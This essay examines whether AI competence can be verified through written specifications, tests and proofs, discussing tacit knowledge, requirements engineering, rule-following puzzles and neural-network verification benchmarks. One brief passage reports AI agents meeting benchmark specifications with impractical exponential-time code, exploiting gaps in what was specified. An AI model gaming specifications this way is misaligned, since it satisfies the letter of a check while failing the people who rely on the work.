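# Can AI competence be verified through explicit specifications and tests?

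## Competence, specifications, tests and tacit knowledge

Before people hand work to an AI system, they want some assurance that it can do the work. Most ways of getting that assurance compare the system's output with something in writing, such as a mathematical specification, a suite of automated tests, a list of grading criteria, or a statement of principles. But much skilled human work depends on knowledge that practitioners use and cannot fully put into words, usually called tacit knowledge. Philosophers and sociologists have argued about its nature since the mid-twentieth century.

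Suppose an AI agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands) fixes a reported bug in an open-source project, and the fix passes every test for that bug. A maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the project, may still send it back because the code is long-winded and ignores the project's conventions. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examines such refusals, though its maintainers were giving hypothetical verdicts on old bugs. METR's *Research Update* (2025) had already described agents whose code worked but needed repairs to its formatting, test coverage or general quality before anyone could easily use it.

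The tests in such a case may be sound. They correctly show that the bug is gone, but the maintainer is also asking whether the code is good enough to keep in the project.

### Competence and the vocabulary of checking

Competence is the ability to do a kind of task well across the cases that arise in use, not only those tested. Performance is what happens on one occasion, and it can make competence look higher or lower than it is. In *Tacit Knowing* (2021), the philosopher Abida Malik does not count success by sheer luck as an ability, and allows that a person with a broken arm may still know how to do what the arm now prevents. An AI system can likewise guess a multiple-choice answer correctly, or fail a task it could normally do because a file did not load.

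The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagines a man who can recite a list of road distances, including the distance from Oxford to Henley. He would get full marks on a quiz drawn from the list, but he cannot work out how far the village of Nettlebed is from Oxford even when told how far it is from Henley. Ryle would say that he has the knowledge as a museum has its exhibits, not as a workshop has its tools. On Ryle's account, when we call someone an expert cook or a good examiner, we credit them with a lasting disposition. Nobody can inspect a disposition directly, so an examiner has to infer it from some performances.

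Several terms need fixing before going further. A *specification* is a written statement of what a system must do, in ordinary or formal language. *Verification* means checking that the system meets its specification, and *validation* means checking that a system which meets its specification also serves the need behind it. Suppose the specification for a payroll program has it round every payment down to the nearest penny. Verification establishes that the program does so. Validation might turn up that the staff's contracts promise rounding up. (People also use "verification" loosely for any check of competence whatever, as in the phrase "verifying AI competence".)

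A *test* runs the system on a chosen case and compares the result with the correct one. Software engineers call whatever determines the correct result the *test oracle*. It may be a stored answer, an assertion (a line of code that reports an error unless some condition holds), a separate program, or a person. The refused bug fix had two oracles, the project's test suite and the maintainer, and their verdicts differed.

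Oracles err by accepting bad work (a *false pass*) or rejecting good work (a *false fail*). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers who attach tests to a code change write them to validate that particular change, not to set a neutral standard for every possible solution. The tests can therefore be too strict and reject a different solution that also works.

### From the need to the code

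Passing a test is evidence only about whether a piece of work satisfies the statement behind the test. The value of that evidence depends on where the statement came from. Mary Shaw, a software engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, explained where such statements come from in *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026), a keynote to the FSE software engineering conference in July 2026. She begins with Michael Jackson's 1995 distinction between the world, where people have needs, and the machine that serves them. The world side includes the actual need, in its full context, and the *requirement*, which represents that need in words. The machine side includes the system with its specification, and the pieces of code inside it, each with its own specification.

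Shaw names a relation that ought to hold at each link. The last column below adds the ordinary checks that bear on it.

| Link | What ought to hold | Checks that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Need and requirement | Fitness for purpose | Validation: trial use, and the verdict of the people who have the need |
| Requirement and system specification | Faithful rendition | Review by people who understand both the work and the software |
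| System specification and system | Conformance | Verification of the whole: system tests, inspection, sometimes proof |
| Module specification and code | Correctness | Verification of a part: unit tests, proof |

Shaw also uses "fitness for purpose" for the whole span from the need to the running code, which is what a user cares about. Automated tests and proofs mostly check the bottom two rows, and the refused bug fix passes those checks. The maintainer's objection concerns the intentions behind the project's design, which the tests don't express and which, Shaw observes, often survive only as oral history.

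Even with machines, a check covers only what someone chose to check. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. As Shaw paraphrases the company's initial analysis, it had validated the code in February, the code had run well for months, and the previous night's release was only data.

Shaw worries most about the row on whether the system specification faithfully renders the requirement, because this step translates the description from the language of the world into the language of the machine, and whoever judges the translation has to understand both. She illustrates this with a simplified version of a case that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson described forty years ago. A computer controlled a chemical reactor in which small amounts of a catalyst set the intensity of the reaction. If a fault occurred,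 the computer was required to leave all "controlled variables" as they were. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve. The system engineers had meant the temperature and pressure in the reactor, but the programmers had taken "controlled variables" to mean values in the software, such as the valve setting. So the program left the valve open, and the reactor overheated.

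A test that compared the valve setting before and after the fault would have passed, and a mathematical proof that the setting never changes during a fault would have been valid, but both would have checked the wrong property.

Shaw sees the same hazard when people ask an AI system for software in plain English and accept the running code it returns. They have gone from requirement to system without showing that any specification in between accurately captures the requirement. If the system also writes a specification, someone still has to compare it with what the person wanted.

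One question to the engineers would have cleared up the reactor case, but not every gap is so easy to close. Shaw distinguishes *implicit* context, which someone could in principle infer from other information, from *tacit* context, which nobody has documented and which people often do not consciously formulate. A thread on the forum of the software company Modular, *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, contains what looks like an implicit case. A contributor had an AI tool write two small functions for capitalising text, and the project rejected them because of constraints that had not been obvious. By the contributor's account, the project would also have rejected them after an hour of careful work by hand, with plenty of tests. The contributor proposes automatically searching earlier discussions before anyone writes code, which would help only if the constraints were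 recorded somewhere.

Shaw illustrates tacit context with a chemical plant she once visited, which had just installed a central control room displaying data from all over the site. The room gave the company less control than expected. Experienced operators had been catching trouble early by noticing a new smell or a change of sound as they walked through the plant, and those who sat in the control room no longer took the walk. A requirement for the room based on the instrument readings would have left out these smells and sounds, and the operators might not have thought to mention them.

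Shaw still favors assurance. She says engineers mostly work until a result is good enough for its purpose. She would have them record in what she calls "credentials" how much confidence each property needs, and require more confidence as failures become more serious and human oversight decreases.

### Polanyi, Ryle and Collins on what people cannot say

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) writes that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." His first example is that he can say he knows how to ride a bicycle, but not how he keeps his balance. Four years later, in *The Tacit Dimension*, he put the point in the form that became well known: "we can know more than we can tell." His example there is that we can recognize a face among thousands without being able to say how.

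Polanyi traces this to the way attention works. Someone driving in a nail attends to the nail and relies on the feel of the hammer in the hand. Polanyi argues that we can say what we are attending to, but we are unsure or quite ignorant of the things we know only by relying on them while we attend to something else. Turning our whole attention to one of those things doesn't help, because it then loses the meaning it had as part of the whole. On this view, an expert may be unable to explain a judgement without being secretive or inarticulate.

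Malik borrows a distinction between weakly and strongly tacit knowledge from the educational theorist Georg Hans Neuweg. Knowledge is weakly tacit if the person who has it cannot state it but an observer might, as a physicist can work out the rules a cyclist follows without knowing it. It is strongly tacit if nobody could state it under any circumstances. Polanyi held the strong version. The difference matters to anyone writing a specification, because someone else might be able to specify what a person knows only in the weakly tacit sense. Polanyi's bicycle example is poor support for the strong version, because a few pages after using it to illustrate tacit knowledge, he gave a formula for balancing a bicycle and saw no contradiction.

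Ryle made a different point, though people often confuse the two. He rejected the belief that doing something intelligently means consulting a rule and then acting on it. He imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all but may still play badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and cannot apply it. A further rule about when to apply the rules would not help, since he would have to know how to apply that one too, and so on without end. Knowing *how* to play therefore cannot consist in knowing *that* certain things are true, however many of them there are. In Ryle's view, rules come later, when someone extracts them from good practice to teach beginners.

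Ryle's argument is compatible with writing the rules down. He says it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, though later in the same address he says that experts in such disciplines can only show us what they know. His argument bears more on how skill is tested than on whether its rules can be written. Reciting even a perfect chess manual would not test whether someone can play chess. Philosophers still dispute whether Ryle found two types of knowledge, and Snowdon raises doubts about it in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, an address that takes up Ryle's title. An examiner does not need to settle that dispute, because a player who knows the maxims but cannot apply them will lose whichever side is right.

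In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, and it struck him as more like picking up a language than collecting pieces of information. His book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps it from being stated. The physician Stephen Henry applied this division to medicine in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), and the examples here are his.

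*Relational* tacit knowledge could be stated but isn't, because people keep secrets or do not realise what somebody else needs to hear. For example, a doctor who is running late fails to notice that his patient is annoyed, though he could have noticed or she could have told him.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge goes unstated because of the limits of human bodies. A patient cannot say exactly when her rash began if its onset depends on slight changes in skin temperature and on antibody levels she cannot feel. A machine could in principle measure both and make the pattern explicit.

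*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and judgements based on it vary with context. In Henry's example, a patient was satisfied with her doctor because he was much kinder than the previous one. She could state this judgement, but it relied on a shared sense of what counts as kindness in a doctor, which Henry does not think anyone could turn into a universal formula.

Collins is more guarded about collective tacit knowledge than his readers sometimes are. Replying to Henry in the Polanyi Society's journal, he says only that nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", and that some genius may yet manage it. He also warns that all three kinds of tacit knowledge feel the same to the person who has them and usually occur together, as they do in his example of the master baker. A machine can take over much of the baking, but Collins thinks it cannot take over the judgement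 of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, and that judgement is the test oracle for bread. The maintainer's refusal probably also combines different kinds, since it seems to rest partly on a house rule that nobody mentioned and partly on a sense of what fellow programmers will tolerate.

Can checking an AI system against written specifications, tests and criteria establish that it is competent at work whose standards nobody has fully written down? Where it cannot, how much do these checks miss, and what other evidence could cover it?

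## Whether unstated skill can still be checked

A short argument leads from tacit knowledge to the conclusion that written checks cannot establish competence:

1. Skilled people use knowledge that they cannot state.
2. A specification contains only what someone has stated.
3. So no specification captures the whole of a skill.
4. So a system that meets a specification has not thereby shown that it has the skill.

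Few specifications come close to a full account of how an expert works, although an observer can sometimes state what the practitioner can't, as a physicist can with cycling. But even if every specification leaves out part of the skill, it doesn't follow that the skill can't be checked, because a specification doesn't have to describe how to do the work. Most specifications describe what the finished work must be like, and people can often describe that without knowing how anyone produces it.

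In *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, Piore describes factory workers who take over new machines from the engineers who installed them. The workers come to understand the job differently from the engineers and have great trouble putting their understanding into words. Piore connects this with the "Horndal effect", named after a Swedish ironworks where productivity rose by an average of two percent a year for 15 years without new capital investment. The economist Kenneth Arrow credited the rise to learning on the job. If he was right, the workers' skill could be seen in the production figures without anyone having to write it down.

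So the argument works only where people cannot state the standard of success either.

### Doing the work, explaining it and judging it

Doing a task, explaining how one does it, and judging whether it was done well are different abilities. Ryle describes a poor chess player who can explain how to play well, while Polanyi could ride a bicycle without being able to explain how. A diner can tell that a sauce has curdled without being able to cook or explain cooking. The legal scholar Daniel Ho retells a story in which the surgeon Atul Gawande asked a fellow surgeon to watch him operate. The colleague noticed that Gawande's elbow was too high and that the operating light had pointed away from the wound for half an hour. Although Gawande had the skill to operate, his colleague was better placed to say what was wrong.

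An examiner needs only the ability to judge. How much of that ability anyone can put in writing depends on the task.

A person may find the prime factors of 91 by trying small primes in turn, or may just remember them. Either way, a checker can verify the answer by multiplying 7 by 13 to get 91 and confirming that both numbers are prime. One right answer is weak evidence of ability with other numbers, but the checker can set more numbers and check those answers the same way.

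Anyone can see whether a cyclist crossed the yard without putting a foot down, even though it is hard to describe how to ride. Similarly, a chess grandmaster may be unable to explain why one position feels better than another, but the rules define checkmate exactly and a short program can apply them. Establishing that someone is a strong player takes many games against good opponents, but it doesn't require anyone to describe the player's intuition.

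Even a result that looks exact can have unstated conditions. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, quotes Collins's example of a martial artist who could win by smashing the opponent's head with a baseball bat. This would satisfy a specification consisting only of the word "win", but Collins says it would not be a right move, because the criteria for a right move belong to the community that practises the art.

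Maintainable code is an in-between case. Code is maintainable, roughly, if other programmers can understand it and later change it without breaking it. This could be measured by counting the hours that next year's changes take and the faults they introduce. But those figures would not be available for a year and would depend on which changes people wanted, so projects rely on a maintainer's judgement instead.

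Some of that judgement can be put into written criteria. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict human decisions, such as whether a project accepts a proposed code change, and compared written criteria with a model trained on past decisions. They use the term "articulability gap" for the shared preference that the model could predict and the criteria could not. The gap was 8 to 28 percent across their software-engineering tasks. They ruled out several other explanations for it but do not claim that it consists of tacit knowledge. If the figures are about right, written criteria cover most of programmers' shared preferences about code, much more than the argument from tacit knowledge suggests.

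Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch (1999) sort actions into two kinds in *A Theory of Interaction*, part of their book *The Shape of Actions*. People try to carry out *mimeomorphic* actions the same way in similar situations, or are at least content to. All other actions are *polimorphic*, and the right behaviour for them depends on the social setting. Writing a genuine love letter, an example associated with Collins and Kusch, is an extreme case of polimorphic action. Driving involves both kinds. The software-testing consultancy DevelopSense gives changing gear as an example of a mimeomorphic action, which most North American drivers leave to the car. Merging into traffic is polimorphic, and so is knowing when to break the letter of a traffic law while keeping to its spirit.

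Writing a love letter is polimorphic. Someone who copied out last year's letter, or sent the same one to two people, would not have repeated the act of writing a love letter. A checker can confirm that the letter contains an endearment and no spelling mistakes, but the letter may still fail, since what counts as warm or excessive depends on the two people and the conventions around them. "Genuine" adds a condition that nobody can check from the text, because it concerns whether the writer meant it. The argument from tacit knowledge succeeds for work like this. Both the method and the standard are unstated, and a system could satisfy every written criterion without having done the job.

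### How people apply a written standard

Even if people manage to write the standard down, somebody still has to apply it to cases, and a rule does not contain instructions for applying it. Ryle raised this difficulty with the chess maxims, and Ludwig Wittgenstein raised it about rules of every kind.

In Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a teacher asks a pupil to write the series 2, 4, 6 and so on. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he was going on in the same way. His answer fits the examples he had seen if he took the instruction to mean "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000" and so on. The teacher can add a rule for interpreting the first one, but the pupil could misread that too.

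Saul Kripke sharpened the puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) with an invented operation that he called "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, all his answers fit both addition and quus, a function that gives the same results as addition for those numbers and gives 5 otherwise. Asked for 68 + 57, he will say 125, but his past answers don't show whether he meant addition all along or quus, which would make 5 the right answer.

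Tests that use only numbers below 57 cannot distinguish a program that adds from one that computes Kripke's function, which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Tests with larger numbers would catch this program, but for any finite set of tests, some wrong program would still pass. Writing "the program shall add the two numbers" into the specification rules out such programs only for readers who already understand "add" in the ordinary way.

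If every rule needed an interpretation, each interpretation would need another, and the regress would never end. Wittgenstein replied that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not another interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in what they do. The regress therefore suggests that written standards work to the extent that the people using them already apply them in the same way, not that such standards are useless. People agree so completely about addition that they can have a machine check it. For other standards, the extent of agreement has to be investigated.

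In *Rules* (2022), the historian Lorraine Daston distinguishes between thick and thin rules. A *thick* rule comes with examples, warnings and exceptions, and its author expects readers to use their judgement. A *thin* rule has none of these and leaves no room for discretion, so it works only while the world stays as predictable as its author supposed. An automated test is about as thin as a rule can get. Health codes contain both kinds. A maximum refrigerator temperature is a thin rule, but Ho notes in *Does peer review work?* that codes also require "adequate spacing" between foods to prevent cross-contamination, and an inspector has to decide what is adequate.

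Ho and Becky Elias, who managed the food programme for Seattle and King County, measured how far inspectors agree on such decisions. In a randomised trial that began in 2014, they assigned half of the county's food inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, each of these inspectors spent one day a week visiting establishments with a randomly chosen colleague. The pair took turns conducting the inspection, scored violations separately and then compared scores. Ho and Elias (2019) report in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* that the two inspectors cited major code items differently in 60 percent of inspections, although they had seen identical conditions and were applying the same code. In one restaurant, two inspectors disagreed about whether a Caesar dressing made with raw eggs was a violation.

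The 60 percent figure counts inspections, so a pair who agreed on nearly everything but split on one major item would presumably count as disagreeing. The figure also doesn't show that the inspectors had tacit expertise that the code left out. The federal model code runs to nearly 800 pages, and some inspectors may not have known parts of it. One inspector, who had thought they knew the code, told the researchers that the comparisons were a "wake-up call". The published accounts also differ slightly on why the pairs disagreed. Ho and Elias say that pairs diverged even when they agreed on the food risks, but in 2016 Ho listed differing assessments of the size of a risk among the reasons.

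The county used the disagreements to find the most confusing items, wrote standards for the common ones, and had the peer-review group discuss them in weekly meetings. The researchers then compared more than 28,000 inspections that staff in both groups had carried out alone. Peer review had led inspectors to detect 17 to 19 percent more violations. The increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations, so the differences between inspectors shrank, though Ho and Elias say that substantial ones remained. The programme combined clearer wording with practice alongside colleagues, so the result does not show how much each contributed. Closer agreement between inspectors also does not establish that their judgments were correct.

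Some of what the inspectors learned from each other was neither secret nor especially deep. Ray Solis, an inspector for 18 years, routinely asked deli managers to take their meat slicers apart, because a slicer that looks spotless can be filthy inside. Three colleagues mentioned picking this up from him. Once someone had noticed the habit, one sentence was enough to describe it.

Adding rules does not reliably reduce disagreement. Ho and Sherman (2017), in *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, cite evidence from criminal sentencing that rules can reduce differences between judges, and evidence from government agencies that overly complex rules can increase differences between officials. Piore mentions large agencies whose staff have wide discretion and still learn to treat similar cases alike. Seattle's inspectors mostly inspected alone, which may partly explain why their judgments had diverged.

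Anyone testing an AI food inspector against the health code would need correct answers to compare it with, and for the Caesar dressing they would have to choose between the judgments of two trained people.

### From building machines to checking them

For a long time, people discussed tacit knowledge mainly as an obstacle to building AI. Programmers had to give computers explicit instructions, so a skill nobody could explain seemed impossible to program. The economist David Autor named this difficulty "Polanyi's paradox" in 2014. According to Piore, Autor believed machines would never completely replace the human capacity to generate and maintain tacit knowledge. Piore calls Autor's conclusions premature, though not necessarily wrong.

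Driving was a favourite example of unstated skill. Lowney reports that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed computers could never drive cars, because driving relies on skills that nobody could lay out as instructions. Collins also argued that computers would never drive through traffic to a destination, because that takes social knowledge. Self-driving cars now do this, so both predictions failed. Lowney is still reluctant to call either man wrong, since he thinks both identified real skills and only misdescribed why those skills resist reduction to rules.

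Pessimistic predictions about machine skill failed because a machine can acquire a skill without anyone stating it first. Engineers can train a neural network to recognise faces without giving it a description of a face. They show it many labelled pictures, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections until its outputs match the labels. Kurt Fenstermacher had already challenged the assumption behind the pessimism in *The Tyranny of Tacit Knowledge* (2005). He argued that a person's inability to put some knowledge into words does not show that the knowledge has no formal representation. He added that even if the knowledge cannot be formally represented as people hold it, a computer might do the same task using a different representation.

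Trained networks support the second of these claims quite well, but Collins and Lowney disagree about whether they also make the skill explicit. Collins holds that if a machine can do what a human body does, people can analyse the machine into parts and state how the parts work together. Lowney replies that a network's intermediate layers are too tangled for this, and that even the programmers have no direct access to what those layers do. If Collins were right in practice as well as in principle, an examiner could verify a skill by inspecting the mechanism. Builders have got round Polanyi's paradox, but it still partly affects examiners, who mostly have to judge today's networks by their output and so depend on having a standard for it.

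Learning from examples can also discard knowledge that people could have stated. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati complained of this in a Communications of the ACM column, calling it "Polanyi's revenge". After researchers succeeded with faces and voices, where nobody could give the machine a theory, they went on to learn everything from data, including tasks with known rules. He mentions a project that used billions of examples to teach a system to solve Rubik's Cube, even though the puzzle's rules are simple. He also had hints from industry that companies were turning their standard operating procedures into training data so that a system could relearn them.

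Kambhampati gives the example of a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, that was easily misled by the ink marks surgeons draw on the skin next to harmless moles. Any dermatologist could have said that the ink is irrelevant, but a system that learns only from pictures can't take that advice, and an examiner who didn't think of ink would not have tested for it. Users can now give language models a written procedure, which addresses part of his complaint, but examiners then also need to check whether the model follows it.

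### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

Unstated skill may still be checkable, because judging is often much easier than doing. Wei gives Sudoku as an example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Solving a puzzle means trying many candidates against the constraints, but checking a finished grid is trivial. He also says that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but checking that it works properly is quick.

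The Sudoku example is sound because a solution only has to satisfy the puzzle's rules. The website example is weaker because clicking around for a few minutes shows that the site works for one user at that moment but not whether it keeps private messages private or whether other engineers will be able to maintain it.

Some tasks are harder to check than to do. *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of Wei's post, includes the examples of an essay whose factual claims take longer to check than the essay took to write, and a scientific hypothesis that takes a moment to propose and years to test. More importantly for examiners, the summary also explains that people can change how hard a task is to check by preparing in advance. A competition mathematics problem becomes easy to mark once somebody has written the answer key, and code becomes easier to check once somebody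 has written thorough tests.

That preparation takes skill, because whoever writes the key must be able to recognise a right answer and put the standard into a form others can apply. NOTA6, following Wei, lists conditions for easy checking, including that there is an objective right and wrong and that the result of the check correlates closely with real quality. Factorising 91 meets both of these conditions, but no amount of preparation will make the love letter meet either.

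Wei is mainly interested in which tasks AI will learn to do. His "verifier's law", as NOTA6 words it, is that the ease of training AI for a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made much the same claim in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces. Karpathy says a task suits this kind of training if the system can start afresh, make many attempts, and have each one scored automatically. In a longer version that MarketNews reposted, he says that older software easily automates what people can specify, while trained systems easily automate what people can verify. By "specify" he seems to mean spelling out the steps, so his contrast is close to that between stating a method and stating a result.

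Karpathy concludes that AI progress is "jagged". Systems improve quickly at mathematics, code and other tasks that resemble puzzles with correct answers, but lag at creative and strategic work and at tasks that need context and common sense. If he is right, AI systems will tend to be best at the tasks that are easiest to check. An employer might reasonably take a human applicant's excellent results on hard puzzles as a sign of good judgement elsewhere. That inference is much weaker for an AI system, because training may have raised its puzzle scores without improving its judgement.

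## Formal specifications and mathematical proof

However many sums a program gets right, some wrong program would have given the same answers, as Kripke's puzzle shows. A mathematical proof can close this gap because it covers inputs that nobody has tried. A proof about a system $f$ establishes a statement of the form

$$\text{for every } x \text{ in } X,\quad P(x, f(x)) \text{ holds,}$$

where $X$ is a stated set of inputs and $P$ is a stated property of the input and output together. For an adding program, $X$ might be all pairs of whole numbers, and $P$ might be that the output is their sum. The proof then rules out every wrong answer at once. It gives no assurance about inputs outside $X$, or about anything $P$ leaves out, such as how long the program takes.

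In AI, $f$ may be a neural network or something a network has produced, such as a program. A proof about the network covers all its future answers to inputs in $X$, while a proof about a program it wrote covers only that program, and the network may still get the next one wrong.

### Interval bounds by hand

A neural network does simple arithmetic in layers, so it is possible to push a whole range of inputs through it at once. Between the sums, many networks apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0. Consider a toy network with two inputs:

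$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

Suppose $x_1$ can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and $x_2$ anything from 0.1 to 0.3, and we want to prove that $y$ is always positive. The smallest possible difference between two quantities is the lowest value of the first minus the highest value of the second, and the largest is the reverse. So:

- $x_1 - x_2$ lies in $[0.4 - 0.3,\ 0.6 - 0.1] = [0.1, 0.5]$. ReLU leaves this alone, so $h_1$ lies in $[0.1, 0.5]$.
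- $x_2 - x_1$ lies in $[0.1 - 0.6,\ 0.3 - 0.4] = [-0.5, -0.1]$. ReLU turns all of it into 0, so $h_2 = 0$.
- $y$ therefore lies in $[0.1, 0.5]$.

The box of inputs contains infinitely many points, and $y$ is at least 0.1 at every one of them.

The method can also fail to prove things that are true. The expression $\text{ReLU}(x_1) - \text{ReLU}(x_1)$ is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent. Each term lies in $[0.4, 0.6]$, so the method puts the difference in $[-0.2, 0.2]$. It therefore can't prove that the output stays within 0.15 of zero, even though it does.

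One remedy is to split the range of $x_1$ into $[0.4, 0.5]$ and $[0.5, 0.6]$. The bound on each half shrinks to $[-0.1, 0.1]$, which is enough for the proof. Another remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of numbers. Since $x_1$ is positive throughout the range, $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ is just $x_1$, and $x_1 - x_1$ cancels to 0.

Formulas get harder to check when the input to a ReLU could be either positive or negative. A verifier can bound the function between two straight lines. For $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, for example, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ lies between 0 and $(x+1)/2$. If those bounds are too loose, the verifier can treat negative and positive $x$ as separate cases, but $n$ such units can give up to $2^n$ combinations of cases, which for 300 units is about $10^{90}$. Practical tools split a unit into cases only where the bounds are too loose to determine whether the property holds.

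### Networks that verifiers can handle

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool has to prove the property or find an input that violates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182.

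That is 94 percent, but most of the networks are tiny by current standards:

| Property to prove | Network | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A drone's controller keeps it stable | Controller and simplified drone physics | 275 |
| Turn advice meets set limits over a range of flight conditions | Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 |
| A small change to the pixels doesn't change the label | Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 |
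| Shifts in sensor readings move the estimated life of an aircraft part in the expected direction | Maintenance predictor | 60,000 to 262,000 |
| A small change to the pixels doesn't change the label | VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million |

Only 18 of the problems involve the VGG-16 classifier. The vision transformers, which their proposers shrank to two or three layers to make verification feasible, label only about 60 percent of unaltered test images correctly.

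Robustness to small changes does not by itself show competence, since a network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust. A more useful figure is *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly under every allowed change. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained to be easy to verify. One, tested on small photographs of ten kinds of object, labels 83.5 percent correctly, but its certified accuracy is 66.0 percent when each pixel value may move by up to 2 steps on a 255-step scale. For changes of up to 8 steps, a different network has 57.2 percent ordinary accuracy and 35.5 percent certified accuracy. The gap between ordinary and certified accuracy is partly due to images on which the verifier ran out of time.

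The allowed changes can be very small. One set of problems concerns a robot's camera, which moves by a hundredth of a millimetre in the example given.

safeNLP, the benchmark closest to a chatbot, is meant to provide assurance that a system will recognise when a user asks whether it is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small classifier with 128 hidden units then classifies. The benchmark's proposers generated rewordings of a question and drew the smallest box containing the resulting points in a 30-dimensional space. A verifier must then prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box, the language model that produced the numbers, or a chatbot's answer to the question.

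Verifiers have bugs too. The competition counted 955 wrong answers from an unfinished tool called Agate, 94 from the fourth-placed NeuralSAT and 1 from the winner. These counts include violations claimed without a usable example. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they catch a false "proved" only when another tool finds a genuine violation or the problem's author has planted one. Rounding also causes errors, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while real networks run on rounded ones. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to supply proofs that a separate program could check.

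Vibecheck, the tool in second place, is largely the work of an AI system, Claude Code, which its makers used to build it in two months. It settled 3,108 problems with no recorded wrong answers. The organisers could judge the tool by its results without having to verify Claude.

### Sorting, and what a specification leaves unsaid

When an AI system writes a program, a proof can show that the program meets its specification without any analysis of the network that wrote it. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, but specifies only that no number in the output may be larger than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list can easily be proved to meet this specification, since an empty list has no numbers out of order.

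The obvious fix is to also require that the output be a permutation of the input, meaning the same numbers, each occurring as many times as before. For whole numbers, the two conditions together allow only one output for each input, so [3, 1, 3] must become [1, 3, 3].

Even so, these conditions leave a good deal unspecified. The program might try every possible ordering until it finds a sorted one, which could take 2.4 quintillion attempts for 20 different numbers. It might overwrite the original list while another part of the software still needs it. If the list holds people sorted by surname, the conditions don't determine whether two people called Lee must stay in their original order. A specification can cover all of this, but only if somebody thinks to include it.

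AI systems do exploit such gaps, though this may not count as cheating. *P³* (2026), a study of how AI agents plan programs and proofs together, notes that agents sometimes meet the specifications in two standard benchmarks with impractical code, including exponential-time algorithms.

A specification usually also has a *precondition*, which limits the inputs it covers. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 short programming tasks, gives the example of a function that removes the item at a given position from a list. The precondition is that the position exists. The *postcondition* is that the resulting list is one item shorter, with earlier items in the same place and later ones moved up by one. If other code calls the function to remove the sixth item of a five-item list, the specification places no requirement on the result.

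### Can AI systems write verified code?

VERINA uses Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic, so nobody has to trust its author. This makes Lean well suited to checking proofs written by AI systems that make plausible mistakes.

When Ye and colleagues tested language models in 2025, the best general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6 percent of the tasks and sound, complete specifications for 52.3 percent. Given one attempt, it proved code correct in only 4.9 percent of cases, while Goedel Prover V2, a specialised theorem-proving model, did so in 11.2 percent. Those figures are now out of date. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested agents that write and prove programs over many attempts, and *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) compared models in Dafny and Verus, two languages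 built for verification. CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 tasks in Lean, also requires the system to write the specification. Sosso, Arora and Spitters reran it with newer agents in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026). Ye, Lou and colleagues moved from single functions to whole software repositories in *Vero* (2026).

| Benchmark | What the system had to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA, 2025 | Prove code correct, one attempt | 11.2% (Goedel Prover V2) |
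| VERINA, in WybeCoder | Write and prove code, many attempts | 64.6% (GPT-5) |
| VERINA, in P³ | Write and prove code from a given specification | 74.6% |
| VERINA tasks, in the vericoding benchmark | Write and prove code in Dafny or Verus | 76.4% in Dafny, 30.7% in Verus (both GPT-5) |
| CLEVER, original evaluation | Write specification, code and proofs | 1 of 161 |
| CLEVER, in Sosso and colleagues | The same | 59 of 161 |
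| Vero, August 2026 | Write and prove code for a whole repository | 27 of 43 |

The rows differ in tools and number of attempts, so they don't form a clean trend. Still, proof was the step where models usually failed in early 2025, and this is no longer true for short programs.

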